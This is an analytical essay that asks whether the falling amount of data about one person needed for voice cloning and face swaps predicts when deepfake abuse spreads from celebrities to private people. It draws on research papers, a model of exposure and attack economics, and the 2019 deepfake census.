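# Falling data requirements as an early sign of how widely an AI misuse will spread

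## What falling data requirements are and what they might predict

Software that imitates, depicts or addresses a particular person needs data about that person, such as recordings of their voice, photographs or video of their face, or a few biographical facts for an email meant to fool them. The *data requirement* of such a tool is the least data about one particular person that it needs to do this at a stated quality. The data requirement for voices and faces fell steeply in the late 2010s. Engineers once had to record a person for many hours to synthesize their voice convincingly. Current systems copy a voice from a few seconds of speech and animate a face from one photograph.

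Falling data requirements may give early warning of who will be harmed next. Unlike most people, film stars, politicians and some executives have hours of clear footage online. While a tool needs that much footage, people who misuse it can target only those who have it. Once it needs only a single photograph, or a clip the length of a voicemail greeting, they can also target a classmate or a neighbour. If this reasoning holds, data requirements fall before the victims change, and legislators, platforms and banks could use the time in between to prepare.

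This prediction might not hold. Abusers may keep preferring famous targets even when the tool needs less data. Ex-partners may already have had enough photographs to use the older tools, in which case the data requirement never protected the people most at risk. Or the main obstacle may have been price, skill or finding the tool.

### A face and a voice

In 2019 the most realistic systems for animating a face needed several minutes of video or a large set of photographs, plus hours of computing, for each new person. Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues (2019), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models*, built one that needed only 1 to 32 frames. They showed people three pictures of the same person, two real and one generated, and asked which was fake. Viewers picked the fake 46% of the time when the system used one frame, 39% with eight frames and 33% with 32,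 which is the rate expected from guessing. The pictures were small still images, and the fakes were animated using the person's own movements. When the researchers used another person's movements, the mismatch was noticeable.

Data requirements for voices started higher. In *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples*, Arık, Chen and colleagues (2018) wrote that building a model of a single speaker took about 20 hours of recordings, and then copied new voices from a few short samples. Later that year, in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) copied voices from about five seconds of speech. The Qwen Team reported needing three seconds in the technical report on its speech model (January 2026). *BabelFake* (2026), a benchmark for deepfake detectors, includes a voice model that typically needs 10 to 30 seconds.

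So the number of seconds needed has hardly changed since 2018, but the copies have improved. Listeners gave the 2018 copies 3.03 out of 5 for similarity to the real speaker, on a test where two genuine recordings of one person scored 4.33, and Jia and colleagues concluded that the copies could be told apart from real recordings. The definition includes the words "at a stated quality" because five seconds for a rough resemblance and five seconds for a voice that fools a parent are different requirements, and the number of seconds alone does not show which one a developer has met.

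### Data about the target and data about everyone else

The three-second figure leaves out most of the data involved. The Qwen Team trained its model on more than five million hours of speech, or about 570 years, before giving it any particular voice to copy. This first stage, called *pretraining*, uses data from many people to train a general model. The model learns what voices have in common, such as how vowels run into consonants and where speakers pause in a sentence. It then only has to learn how a new person's voice differs from the rest, which takes far less data.

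There are two main ways to add the new person. *Fine-tuning* trains the general model further on data about one person, style or task, so that its internal settings shift towards the target. An *identity encoder* is a network that turns a short recording or a photograph into numbers that describe a voice or face, with no new training. Jia and colleagues trained theirs to judge whether two clips came from the same speaker. To do that well, the encoder has to give clips of one person similar numbers whatever the words or background noise. A separate network then learned to read text aloud in the voice described by such numbers. Given a clip of a new speaker, the encoder produces 256 numbers, which the second network uses to speak in that person's voice.

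Arık and colleagues compared the two approaches on a four-point similarity scale, where genuine recordings of the same speaker scored 3.91 and recordings of different speakers scored 1.52. Fine-tuning the whole model scored 2.59 with one sample and 3.16 with ten, while the encoder on its own scored 2.48 and 2.85. Fine-tuning took up to five minutes per voice, and the encoder took under four seconds. An attacker with one clip therefore loses little similarity by using the encoder, but an attacker with ten gets a noticeably closer match by fine-tuning.

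Training on more data about strangers also improves the copy of one person. When Jia and colleagues raised the number of speakers used to train the encoder from 1,200 to 18,000, similarity rose from 2.23 to 3.03 out of 5, with the target's clip still at about five seconds. They used a larger network for the larger collections, so the extra speakers may not account for the whole gain. Zakharov and colleagues found something similar with faces. When they used a training collection with about ten times as many videos, viewers' success at spotting a fake made from one frame dropped from 62% to 46%, though the two collections also differed in resolution and frame rate. The data requirement can therefore fall without anybody gathering anything new about the person being copied, and a photograph that was harmless when they posted it can later be enough to copy them.

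How much target data does pretraining replace? The best measurement comes from a different field. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained language models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and asked how much more code a model of the same size would have needed to do as well from scratch. When fine-tuning data was scarce, the answer followed a simple rule:

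$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_T$ is the amount of extra code a model would need to do as well without pretraining, $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, $N$ is the size of the model, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. In one case, a pretrained model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of code did as well as a model trained without pretraining on roughly a thousand times as much code. With the measured $\alpha$ of 0.18, cutting the fine-tuning data to a tenth only reduces $D_T$ to about two thirds of its previous value. Pretraining helps most when specific data is scarce, as it is for someone trying to imitate a private person.

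The constants can't be assumed to hold for faces or voices, since Hernandez and colleagues measured only one kind of transfer. There is also reason to expect that data requirements won't fall to zero. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds a term for a "transfer gap", the part of the problem that remains after unlimited pretraining and that only specific data can reduce. A person's likeness must have such a gap, because no amount of other people's speech contains the sound of a voice the model wasn't trained on.

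### The data-to-performance curve

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) gives a simple formal account of what happens when systems need less data. It starts from a *data-to-performance curve*, a function $f$ that gives the performance $p = f(d)$ a system reaches with a quantity of data $d$. *Data efficiency* (also called sample efficiency) is how well a system performs for a given amount of data, so improving it raises the curve.

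They assume that the curve always rises with more data and that, beyond some point, each additional unit of data improves performance by less than the one before. Both assumptions are approximations. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, review decades of such curves and find that many follow a power law or an exponential, some show performance getting worse with more data, and no formula fits them all. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, checked a large database and found that about 14% of curves significantly broke one assumption or the other. The rate was 1.5% for decision trees and 28% for a basic neural network. Their data were tables of figures, not speech, but the voice-cloning results also contain a dip. When Arık and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, listeners rated its naturalness 2.98 with three samples, 2.67 with five and 3.16 with ten.

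Dips like that matter less here than they would to an engineer. The data requirement for quality $q$, written $d^*$, is the smallest $d$ at which $f(d)$ reaches $q$. It exists even if the curve fluctuates at larger $d$, although fluctuations near the threshold make it harder to measure.

Tucker and colleagues then model better efficiency in three ways. Each has a different consequence for $d^*$, which follows directly from the algebra:

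| New curve | What the improvement resembles | New data requirement |
|---|---|---|
| $f(d + c)$, with $c > 0$ | Giving every user a fixed amount of extra data | $d^* - c$ |
| $f(a \cdot d)$, with $a > 1$ | Making each piece of data worth $a$ pieces | $d^* / a$ |
| $f(g(d))$, with $g(d) > d$ | Any improvement, larger at some amounts of data than at others | The $d$ at which $g(d) = d^*$ |

They suggest the additive form for pretraining on other data, and the multiplicative form for better sensors or better-chosen examples. For imitation, the additive form implies that if $c$ grew larger than $d^*$, the tool could copy a stranger with no data on that person. The multiplicative form avoids this problem, because a requirement divided by $a$ never reaches zero, but it implies that pretraining helps someone with one clip as much as someone with a thousand. The code experiments point to the third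 form. In the rule that Hernandez and colleagues fitted, $g(d)$ equals $d + k\,d^{\alpha}N^{\beta}$, so pretraining multiplies the data by a factor that is very large for tiny amounts and shrinks as the data grows. If likenesses behave the same way, progress in pretraining helps much more with imitating obscure people than famous ones.

### Who can build and who can be targeted

Each of these shifts has two effects, which Tucker and colleagues call the *access effect* and the *performance effect*. The access effect is the move to the left, where any given level of performance takes less data, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is the move upward, where any given amount of data yields better performance. The drop from 20 hours of speech to a few samples is an access effect. When Jia and colleagues kept the clip at five seconds and enlarged the encoder's training set, the resulting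 rise in similarity was a performance effect.

They note that deepfake systems needing thousands of hours of video would be much less disruptive than those needing only 32 frames, and they call data efficiency "a crucial parameter in judging misuse potential". But they don't conclude that misuse must grow, because defenders get more efficient systems too. The net result depends on whether attack or defence has the natural advantage in a given field, how widely people adopt the defences, and which side gains more from each improvement. For instance, software that finds security flaws helps both attackers and the programmers trying to patch those flaws first. On this account, a low data requirement indicates what an attacker can attempt, but not how often the attempt succeeds.

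The access effect, though, concerns who can *build* a system. On their horizontal axis, $d$ is a dataset that a company or government agency owns, and as the curve shifts, actors with smaller datasets gain access. In the hypothesis about victims, $d$ is the recordings or photographs that exist of one person, so the same shift increases the number of people who can be *targeted*. The mathematics is the same, but the two kinds of access can change independently. If a company keeps a voice cloner that needs only three seconds of audio behind strict identity checks, almost everyone can be targeted, but by very few attackers. A free program that needs hundreds of photographs of a person is available to many more attackers, but they can use it against fewer people.

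In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) already expected progress in AI to expand the set of actors who can carry out an attack, the rate at which they do it, and the set of plausible targets. They argued that when software does the research and the writing, it becomes worth attacking people who previously had too little money to justify the labour. The data hypothesis adds a second route, in which a person becomes a possible target once the tool requires no more material than exists about them. How many people that covers at a given requirement (the *exposed share*) is a separate question.

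In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) apply the same two effects to computing power. They argue that large investors normally keep their lead as capabilities spread, because each gain in efficiency helps them too, but that others can catch up on tasks with a performance ceiling, where the leaders can't improve any further. Imitation has such a ceiling, since a fake can't do better than pass for real. In the test by Zakharov and colleagues, 32 frames were enough to make fakes that viewers could only guess at, so by that measure a film star with a hundred thousand pictures online was no easier to fake than someone with 32.

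### What would count as a warning

A *leading indicator* is a measurable quantity that changes before the outcome that people use it to predict. Building permits, for example, rise before construction does. For the data requirement, the outcome is harm to *private people*, meaning those without a public profile. The *warning time* is the interval between a fall in the requirement and measurable harm to them.

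Coming first is a weak test. Almost everything about generative AI improved between 2018 and 2026, so nearly any technical measure from those years will have moved before nearly any rise in abuse. The data requirement is worth watching only if it predicts *whom* the abuse reaches, and does so better than price or realism would. (There is a practical obstacle as well: Tucker and colleagues knew of no record of how data efficiency had changed over time.)

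The data requirement is naturally compared with the *target mix*, the proportions of public figures and private people among those a misuse is aimed at. The mix can mislead because it leaves out the number of attacks. If attacks on celebrities go from 100 to 1,000 a year while attacks on private people go from 10 to 100, the mix stays the same even though ten times as many private people are attacked. Those numbers could result from a tool becoming more popular. If a lower data requirement had opened up new targets, the private share should have grown too.

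Counts of victims should also distinguish the *person imitated*, whose likeness the attacker uses, from the *person harmed*. In a fake sexual image they are the same person, but in fraud they often are not. Brundage and colleagues describe spear phishing, an attack by personalised message, in which the attacker often poses as the victim's friend or colleague. A caller who clones a young man's voice to get money from his grandmother needs a recording of him, but only needs to know her phone number and that she has a grandson. The data requirement for the voice limits who can be imitated, but places almost no limit on who can lose money. For example, a swindler who clones a famous investor's voice harms private people, although the person imitated is a celebrity. A count of fraud victims therefore cannot test the hypothesis unless it also records whose voice was imitated.

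## How the data a tool needs limits whom it can be used against

Let $E(d)$ be the share of people about whom an attacker can obtain at least $d$ usable items, such as photographs, videos or seconds of clear speech. Anyone with 20 photographs online also has one, so as $d$ falls, $E(d)$ rises or stays level. If a tool needs $d^*$ items, the share of people exposed to it is $E(d^*)$. Engineers can find $d^*$ by testing the tool, but $E$ depends on what people post and who can see it, so estimating $E$ requires a survey.

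### A worked example

Suppose a country has 10 million people, of whom 1% have at least 250 usable public photographs of themselves, 30% have at least 20 and 90% have at least one. These percentages are invented, though one early face-swap service did ask for 250 photographs. A tool that needs 250 photographs can depict 100,000 people. If the requirement falls to 20, the tool can depict 3 million, and if it falls to one, 9 million.

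When a tool needs fewer photographs, the number of people newly exposed depends on how many have enough photographs for the new requirement but too few for the old one. The exposed population therefore doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the technical improvement. Going from 250 photographs to 20 is a 12.5-fold improvement, and it multiplies the exposed population by 30, adding 2.9 million people. Going from 20 to one is a 20-fold improvement but only triples the exposed population, although it adds more people (6 million).

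Predicting the target mix takes a further assumption about whom attackers prefer. Suppose that 50,000 of the country's people are public figures, that all of them have at least 250 photographs online, and that attackers pick each public figure $w$ times as often as each exposed private person. If $u$ is the share of the population who are public figures (here 0.5%), then

$$\text{private share of victims} = \frac{E(d^*) - u}{E(d^*) - u + wu}$$

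| Photographs needed | Exposed private people | Private share of victims, no preference ($w = 1$) | Private share of victims, strong preference for the famous ($w = 100$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 20 | 2,950,000 | 98% | 37% |
| 1 | 8,950,000 | 99% | 64% |

If attackers have no preference for famous targets, the mix of victims has changed almost completely by the time the tool needs 20 photographs, and it changes little as the requirement falls from 20 to one. If attackers strongly prefer famous targets, private people go from one victim in 100 to almost two in three, even though that preference stays the same. So if celebrities still make up a third of victims when a tool needs one photograph, that doesn't refute the data hypothesis, because attackers may simply prefer to target celebrities.

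Once a tool needs only one photograph, its data requirement no longer indicates how much further the abuse will spread. The 10% of people with no usable photograph stay out of reach, but abuse of everyone else can still grow tenfold if the tool becomes free or easier to find, with no change in the data requirement.

The meaning of "usable" can still change. If an early version needs a sharp frontal portrait and a later one accepts a face in the back row of a team photograph, the count stays at one while $E(1)$ rises. Exposure through speech probably levels off before the count gets that low. People who have posted video of themselves talking have usually posted more than a few seconds of it, so cutting a requirement from five seconds to three would expose few new people.

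### What people post

The closest thing to a measurement of $E(d)$ comes from TikTok. Bestvater (2024), in *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok*, surveyed 2,745 American adults who used the app in August 2023, and examined the accounts of 869 who volunteered their usernames. About half (52%) had ever posted a video, and 40% had posted a public one. The median poster had six public videos. The most active quarter of users had produced 98% of all the public videos, and a distribution this uneven makes a high data requirement very restrictive.

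*Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey, found that 37% of American adults used TikTok. If 40% of those users had a public video, as in 2023, about 15% of adults would have had at least one. Between 7% and 10% would have had six or more, depending on whether Bestvater's median includes posters whose videos are all private. On these figures, a tool that needed one video instead of six could be used against about one and a half to two times as many people.

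This estimate could be too high, because many videos never show the poster's face or voice, and people willing to give a researcher their username may be less private than the rest. It could also be too low, because it leaves out every other platform and videos that somebody else posted.

There seems to be no comparable count for photographs, but $E(1)$ must be much higher for them. An archived 2016 help page shows that Facebook treated a user's name, profile picture and cover photo as public information. *Privacy on Facebook*, a guide from the New Zealand online safety organisation Netsafe, also describes the profile picture as always public and notes that some people choose one without their face for that reason. Gottfried and Park found that 71% of American adults used Facebook. Even if a fair number of them don't show their face, probably around half of American adults have a named photograph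 of their face on that one site. Employers' websites, sports clubs and other people's posts would add more, so the invented 90% is not absurd, but it should not be quoted as a measurement.

How many people a tool that needs only one item can be used against therefore depends on the item. One photograph probably exposes most adults, while one public video exposes a minority, at least on TikTok. Exposure also varies with age. Gottfried and Park found that 80% of adults under 30 used Instagram, against 19% of those 65 and older, so a tool that works from Instagram photographs exposes younger adults far more than older ones.

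Usage figures overstate exposure, since many users only look at what others post. In a poll of 1,000 American adults in early 2025, reported in Verasight's *Day-to-day updates are what Americans post most on social media*, 20.7% said they didn't post on social media. In Britain the share who post may be falling. According to *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), by the communications regulator Ofcom, 49% of adult social media users actively posted, shared or commented, down from 61% in 2024. Ofcom calls the trend only indicative because it changed its survey method. Some of the people it interviewed had stopped posting altogether, and others preferred posts that disappear. The market research firm YPulse reports in *Are Teens Going Private on Social Media?* (2026) that teenagers are more likely than older people to keep their accounts private.

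So the share of people exposed can fall while the data requirement stays the same. It probably falls slowly, because someone who stops posting today still has ten years of photographs online unless they delete them. Even then, anyone who saved a copy still has it.

### Why attackers ignore most of the people they could reach

Having enough data about someone only makes an attack possible. The attacker must also expect to gain more than the attack costs:

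$$pG > c_{\text{data}} + c_{\text{fake}} + rS$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the attack works and $G$ is what the attacker gains from success, which need not be money. $c_{\text{data}}$ is the time and money needed to choose a person and collect their data, and $c_{\text{fake}}$ is the time and money needed to make the fake and use it. The last term is the chance of punishment, $r$, multiplied by its severity, $S$. A lower data requirement raises the exposed share and also reduces $c_{\text{data}}$, because collecting and sorting 250 photographs takes longer than saving one, even when the target is a film star.

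Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, applies a condition like this to crime committed for money. He argues that people overlook the cost of choosing whom to attack and of turning access into cash. Thieves who steal a bank password still need a "money mule", a person who receives the stolen funds and sends them on in a form the bank can't reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of passwords does. Someone who can clone any voice in the country has the same problem collecting the money once a victim agrees to pay.

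Herley divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. A *scalable* attack, such as spam, costs hardly any more when it reaches twice as many people. The cost of a *non-scalable* attack grows in proportion to the number of targets, since each one takes extra work. Attacks that use knowledge of the victim are usually non-scalable, because somebody has to find out details such as where the victim went to school or the name of their dog.

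Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls a target viable if attacking them yields a profit, and shows that attacking everyone pays only if the viable share of the population exceeds $C/(G_{\text{net}} + C)$, where $C$ is the cost of one attack and $G_{\text{net}}$ is the profit from a success. If 1% of people are viable, the profit from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of an attack. A hypothetical fraud that yields $1,000 before costs and takes $10 of labour per attempt needs one viable person in 100 to break even. If software cuts the labour to 10 cents, one in 10,000 is enough. The lower cost could add many new victims even if the data requirement stayed the same.

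An attacker who can't afford to try everyone has to guess who is viable, and most of the viable people then escape. Herley considers an attacker who is good at this, ranking a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. If attacking the most promising 1% of the population would be unprofitable, this attacker maximizes profit by attacking only about 5% of the viable people. If attacking even the most promising 0.1% would be unprofitable, the figure drops to about 0.2%.

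The work needed to make each fake could also explain who the early victims were, which is a difficulty for the data hypothesis. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) argues that effort spent on individuals is profitable only where value is visible and concentrated in a few people, as wealth and fame are. He notes that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. An attacker who had to spend a day on each fake would therefore choose celebrities and executives even if every person in the country had 250 photographs online. Early fakes took a lot of both data and work, so the two explanations fit the early victims equally well. Separating them requires cases where the data requirement and the amount of work changed at different times.

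A low data requirement may matter mainly because it makes attacks scalable. A program can collect one profile picture from each of a million accounts, but it can't collect 250 photographs of each person, because for most people that many don't exist. If so, $E(d)$ and cost aren't rival explanations, and who gets attacked would change most when the requirement falls low enough for software to collect the data. Herley's argument still applies to whatever the software can't do, such as talking to a suspicious relative for half an hour, though language models now do some of that too.

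### A percent of a percent

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, ask why so few people come to harm when so many have terrible security. In their best-known example, a person uses a dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1% of customers do this, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% and the bank username for 1%. An attacker would then get into one account for every million people attacked. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same account and have to share what is in it.

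The number of victims is a product of several factors, and the exposed share is only one of them. Suppose a fraud uses a cloned voice to ask a relative for money, the attacker can find the right relative's phone number for 1% of people, and 1% of those relatives would pay. The attacker can then expect 30 successes per million people if 30% of people are exposed, and 90 if 90% are. Victims triple, as the model predicts, but this doesn't show whether either number would cover the cost of a million attempts. An attacker who found a better way to match people with their relatives could gain far more than they would from the wider exposure.

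Florêncio and Herley also point out that an attack may never appear because a cheaper one does the same job. In the "Stuck in London" scam, for example, a swindler takes over somebody's account and writes to their friends, claiming to be stranded abroad and in need of money. The swindler needs no recording or photograph to impersonate a private person this way. Herley (2016) cites an estimate that scams of this type brought in $10 million worldwide, and classes them as non-scalable because of the labour involved. So swindlers were already impersonating private people when voice cloning still took hours of speech, and labour kept the numbers down. A voice clone adds to the harm only where it succeeds and a text message would have failed.

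Competition between attackers limits fraud further. *Small World*, a paper on attackers who pursue the same victims, shows that several of them together always extract less than one would alone. This result applies to money, which a victim can lose only once. One abuser's fake sexual image takes nothing away from the next abuser, so there is no reason to expect competition to protect anyone from that kind of abuse.

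Florêncio and Herley treat the risk of arrest as negligible, which is reasonable for a stranger in another country but less so for a pupil whose whole class knows who made the picture. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) argue in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that punishing misuse after the fact can discourage it. If they are right, an enforced law raises $rS$ most for attackers who live near their victims.

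### People who already have the photographs

All of this concerns attacks by strangers who want money. Florêncio and Herley say their model excludes attackers who know the victim and those who act out of revenge, jealousy or curiosity. Herley (2016) leaves open which people are most at risk from non-financial attacks.

This exclusion matters because a stranger needs a population in which the average attack is profitable, while a man who wants to humiliate his former girlfriend cares only about reaching her. Florêncio and Herley show that an attacker fixed on one person picks whatever method has the best chance of success for its cost, so any single weakness is enough.

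Such a man also has more data. $E(d)$ depends on who is collecting, and a partner's phone may hold hundreds of photographs of someone who has never posted one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of people are close to somebody who holds 250 usable photographs of them, and 99% are close to somebody who holds at least one. When the requirement falls from 250 photographs to one, exposure to strangers rises from 1% to 90%, but exposure to close acquaintances rises only from 60% to 99%. The high requirement never protected the majority from the people most likely to bear a grudge. If anything protected them, it was the skill and time needed to make a fake.

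A falling data requirement probably makes the most difference for attackers who are neither strangers nor intimates of the target, such as classmates, colleagues and neighbours. They know the target well enough to have a motive, but may have only a class photograph or what they can see as an approved follower. A private account keeps out strangers but doesn't protect against these acquaintances. If the data hypothesis is right, the attackers should change along with the victims. While a tool needs hundreds of photographs, most private victims should know their attacker intimately. As the requirement falls, more of the attackers should be people who barely know them. If the tool instead became cheaper and easier to use but needed the same data, abuse by ex-partners should rise as well.

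### How good the fake has to be

How much data is enough depends on what the attacker wants to do with the result. Tucker and colleagues observe that many products, such as self-driving cars, have no value until their performance passes a threshold. Attacks also have thresholds, which vary widely. Someone impersonating a chief executive on a live call has to convincingly answer questions from a person who knows the executive. A fake sexual image can humiliate its subject even when everyone who sees it knows it's fake.

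In the talking-head test by Zakharov and colleagues, an attacker needed one frame to fool about half of the viewers and 32 frames to reduce all of them to guessing. If frames were as scarce as photographs, the exposed share in the invented country would be 90% for the first goal and less than 30% for the second. In practice, a few seconds of video contain more than 32 frames, although near-identical frames may be less useful to a system than varied ones. The estimate of the exposed share will be far off unless it measures data in the units that people actually post.

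The quality an attack needs can also rise over time. If families agree on a password for emergencies, or banks stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, a copy that used to be good enough no longer works. The attacker may need a better copy, which takes more data, or no amount of data may help. The exposed share for that fraud then falls, even though the tool still needs as little data as before to produce the same voice.

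## Face-swap videos, which needed hundreds of photographs

*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) traces the word "deepfake" to a Reddit user who opened a forum of that name on 2 November 2017. Members used software to put the faces of famous actresses onto the bodies of pornographic performers. This was an early AI form of *non-consensual intimate imagery*, meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. NPR (2018) quoted Samantha Cole, a journalist at VICE's technology site Motherboard, as saying that celebrities and porn performers were easy targets because so many images of them were public. If that was the main reason, most private people should have been out of reach until face swaps needed fewer pictures.

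### Why the software needed so many pictures

The face swaps of 2017 to 2019 typically relied on two kinds of network. An *encoder* reduces a picture of a face to a list of numbers, and a *decoder* tries to rebuild the picture from those numbers. The software trains a single encoder on pictures of two people, the performer in the original video (A) and the target (B), but gives each of them a separate decoder. If $E$ is the encoder, $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the decoders, and $x_A$ and $x_B$ are pictures of the two people, training tries to make both of these errors small:

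$$\lVert x_A - D_A(E(x_A))\rVert \qquad \lVert x_B - D_B(E(x_B))\rVert$$

Each decoder draws only one person's face, so the encoder's output needs little information about whose face it is. The numbers it outputs mostly capture what changes from picture to picture, such as the direction of the head, the shape of the mouth and the lighting. Each decoder stores what its person looks like. To make the swap, the software encodes a frame of the performer and passes the numbers to the target's decoder. The result, $D_B(E(x_A))$, is the target's face with the performer's pose and expression.

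In the basic version, the target's decoder learns to generate faces only from pictures of the target. If none of them shows her looking down to the left with her mouth open, video frames with that pose will probably look blurred or wrong. The pictures therefore have to cover the poses in the video, and a large number of similar portraits isn't enough. One early user quoted in IBTimes UK's *Deepfakes* warned that the method only worked well for simple videos without much head movement.

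Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, studied the largest public site for these videos. Its guides recommended between 3,000 and 15,000 images of the target, from many angles and with many expressions. The images could be frames from a video, so the target didn't have to be a film star. At 25 frames a second, 3,000 frames is two minutes of footage and 15,000 is ten minutes. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019) reports that the maker of one fake took thousands of images of a young German blogger's face from a single hair tutorial. Consecutive frames are often nearly identical, so two minutes of someone staring at the camera would be less useful than 3,000 varied images.

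### The same problem with 32 frames

The talking-head system that Zakharov and colleagues built in 2019 needed at most 32 frames because it divided the work differently. An identity encoder described the person from those frames, and a separate line drawing showed the pose by marking the positions of the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. A generator then combined the two into a picture.

During pretraining, the system repeatedly received eight frames from a video of a stranger and had to generate another frame from the same video. It therefore learned from other people how a face changes as it turns, whereas a face-swap decoder had to learn this from pictures of the target. When the researchers used random values instead of the encoder's starting point for a new person, fine-tuning produced no plausible images. With the encoder's starting point, fine-tuning on 32 frames took about four and a half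 minutes.

Fine-tuning wasn't necessary for a target with only one picture. Zakharov and colleagues also trained a version that relied on the encoder alone, and viewers picked out its one-frame fakes 43% of the time, compared with 46% for the fine-tuned version. With 32 frames, the fine-tuned version was better, at 33% compared with 38% for the encoder-only version. Voice cloning showed a similar pattern.

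The talking heads made from 32 frames had a noticeable mismatch when they followed another person's movements. A face swap has to do this, so the result did not mean that abusers could now make one from 32 frames. Tools that needed little data reached abusers later. In 2023, Han and colleagues found that members of the site had linked to 141 code repositories, 17 of which held tools designed to work with little data, some supposedly with one image. Some members praised these tools for simple videos, and others complained that they failed on complicated ones. The data requirement had therefore fallen for rough face swaps, but good ones still took thousands of images, according to the guides. Dating the fall from the 2019 laboratory result would have been years too early for the better videos.

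### The 2019 census

In September 2019 Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed deepfake detectors, published what *IEEE Spectrum* called the first major audit of deepfakes on the open web. For the audit, Ajder and colleagues searched for videos in June and July. They used Google and forum links to find sites devoted to pornographic deepfakes, searched the ten most popular mainstream pornography sites, and checked YouTube channels and other video sites for non-pornographic examples. They counted 14,678 videos, 96% of them pornographic. This was almost twice the 7,964 videos they had found the previous December.

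Ajder and colleagues identified the people depicted in the pornographic videos by extracting names from the titles and pages of the five deepfake pornography sites with the most videos, then looking them up in Wikidata, a public database. All of the subjects were women, of whom 99% worked in entertainment and 1% in news and media.

The census also examined services that made videos to order. One asked for 250 photographs of the target and took two days to process them. IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reports that most of the apps and services needed about 250 images. So the tools needed many images, and almost all the targets were celebrities, as the data hypothesis predicts.

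But the method could hardly have found private people. Ajder and colleagues chose Wikidata because it can be used to identify well-known people even when a title misspells their name. A private woman would normally have no entry, and the published breakdown has no category for people who couldn't be identified. The 99% is therefore best read as a share of the subjects identified through Wikidata. Elsewhere in the report, Ajder and colleagues write that deepfake pornography had already harmed private individuals as well as celebrities.

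Even if everyone in the videos could be identified, a count of public uploads would overrepresent famous people. Someone who fakes a colleague may show the video to a few friends or to nobody, while the owner of a site funded by advertising wants faces that visitors will search for. One such owner told a reporter that celebrities were among the biggest draws. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, one fake of the actress Scarlett Johansson had more than 1.5 million views on a major pornography site, while a fake of a private woman had just over 400.

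How strong would this bias have to be? Suppose that private people were the subjects of 10% of all face swaps. A census would put their share at 1% if it was 11 times as likely to find a celebrity fake as a private one. This is easy to believe when some makers never post their videos at all. If the true share were half, the census would have to be 99 times as likely to find the celebrity fakes, which is a lot to ask. So the census is weak evidence that private people were a minority of targets, but it says little about how small a minority. (It also largely skipped the dark web and sites outside the English-speaking internet.)

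### Private victims from the first winter

Private people became targets almost immediately, according to press reports. VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* says forum members had produced a user-friendly app by mid-January 2018. On 26 January, Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018) cited a Motherboard report that people were using an app to make videos of women they knew. In one example IBTimes UK gives from the same report, a person had downloaded hundreds of images from a classmate's Instagram and Facebook pages. In another, a man wanted a video of his ex-girlfriend and wrote that he had no good footage of her but plenty of good photographs.

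This was less than three months after the Reddit forum opened. In that time the software had become much easier to use, but nothing in these reports suggests that it needed less data. Ease of use is therefore the more likely reason that private people became targets so early. The evidence is inconclusive, since nobody counted these cases and some posters described only what they hoped to do.

The best-documented private victim of the period is a woman in her forties whose video had 400 views. The man who requested it supplied 491 photographs of her face, many from her Facebook account, and offered to pay for good work. A team on a deepfake site delivered the video in two days. A Washington Post reporter found the woman with a reverse-image search, but neither of them could identify the man.

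She had almost twice the 250 photographs that a commercial service required. Nobody seems to have measured how many people have that many, but it can't be rare among those who have used Facebook for ten years and have friends who photograph them. The requirement protected people who seldom appeared in pictures, but it gave active social media users much less protection, especially from anyone they had accepted as a friend.

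An attacker also didn't need much skill, because someone who couldn't run the software could pay someone who could. Makers who took requests told the reporter that the going rate was about $20 a video. The buyer still had to find a forum where makers took requests and trust a stranger on it, which probably kept many people away.

### A site with a rule against private targets

MrDeepFakes opened in February 2018, eight days after Reddit removed the original forum. By November 2023 it held 43,000 videos depicting about 3,800 people, and Han and colleagues looked into the 1,942 people who appeared most often. Of these, 58% were actors and 30% were musicians, and some were both. The researchers suggest actors may be so common partly because films and publicity provide so much clear footage of their faces.

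The site also allowed only celebrities as targets, and among other conditions they needed more than 100,000 followers on Instagram, YouTube, Twitter or Twitch, or 200,000 on TikTok. This rule would keep the number of private targets low however little data the software needed, so the site's mix of targets cannot show how the data requirement affected who was targeted.

It's unclear whether the celebrity rule was already in force when Deeptrace made its count. In January 2019, The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted the owner of an unnamed ten-month-old site whose only rules were that targets be adults and not appear "in a negative way". That age would fit MrDeepFakes, and the site had an active forum for personal requests. If it was the same site, the celebrity rule came later, but it could still have been adopted before Deeptrace's count that summer.

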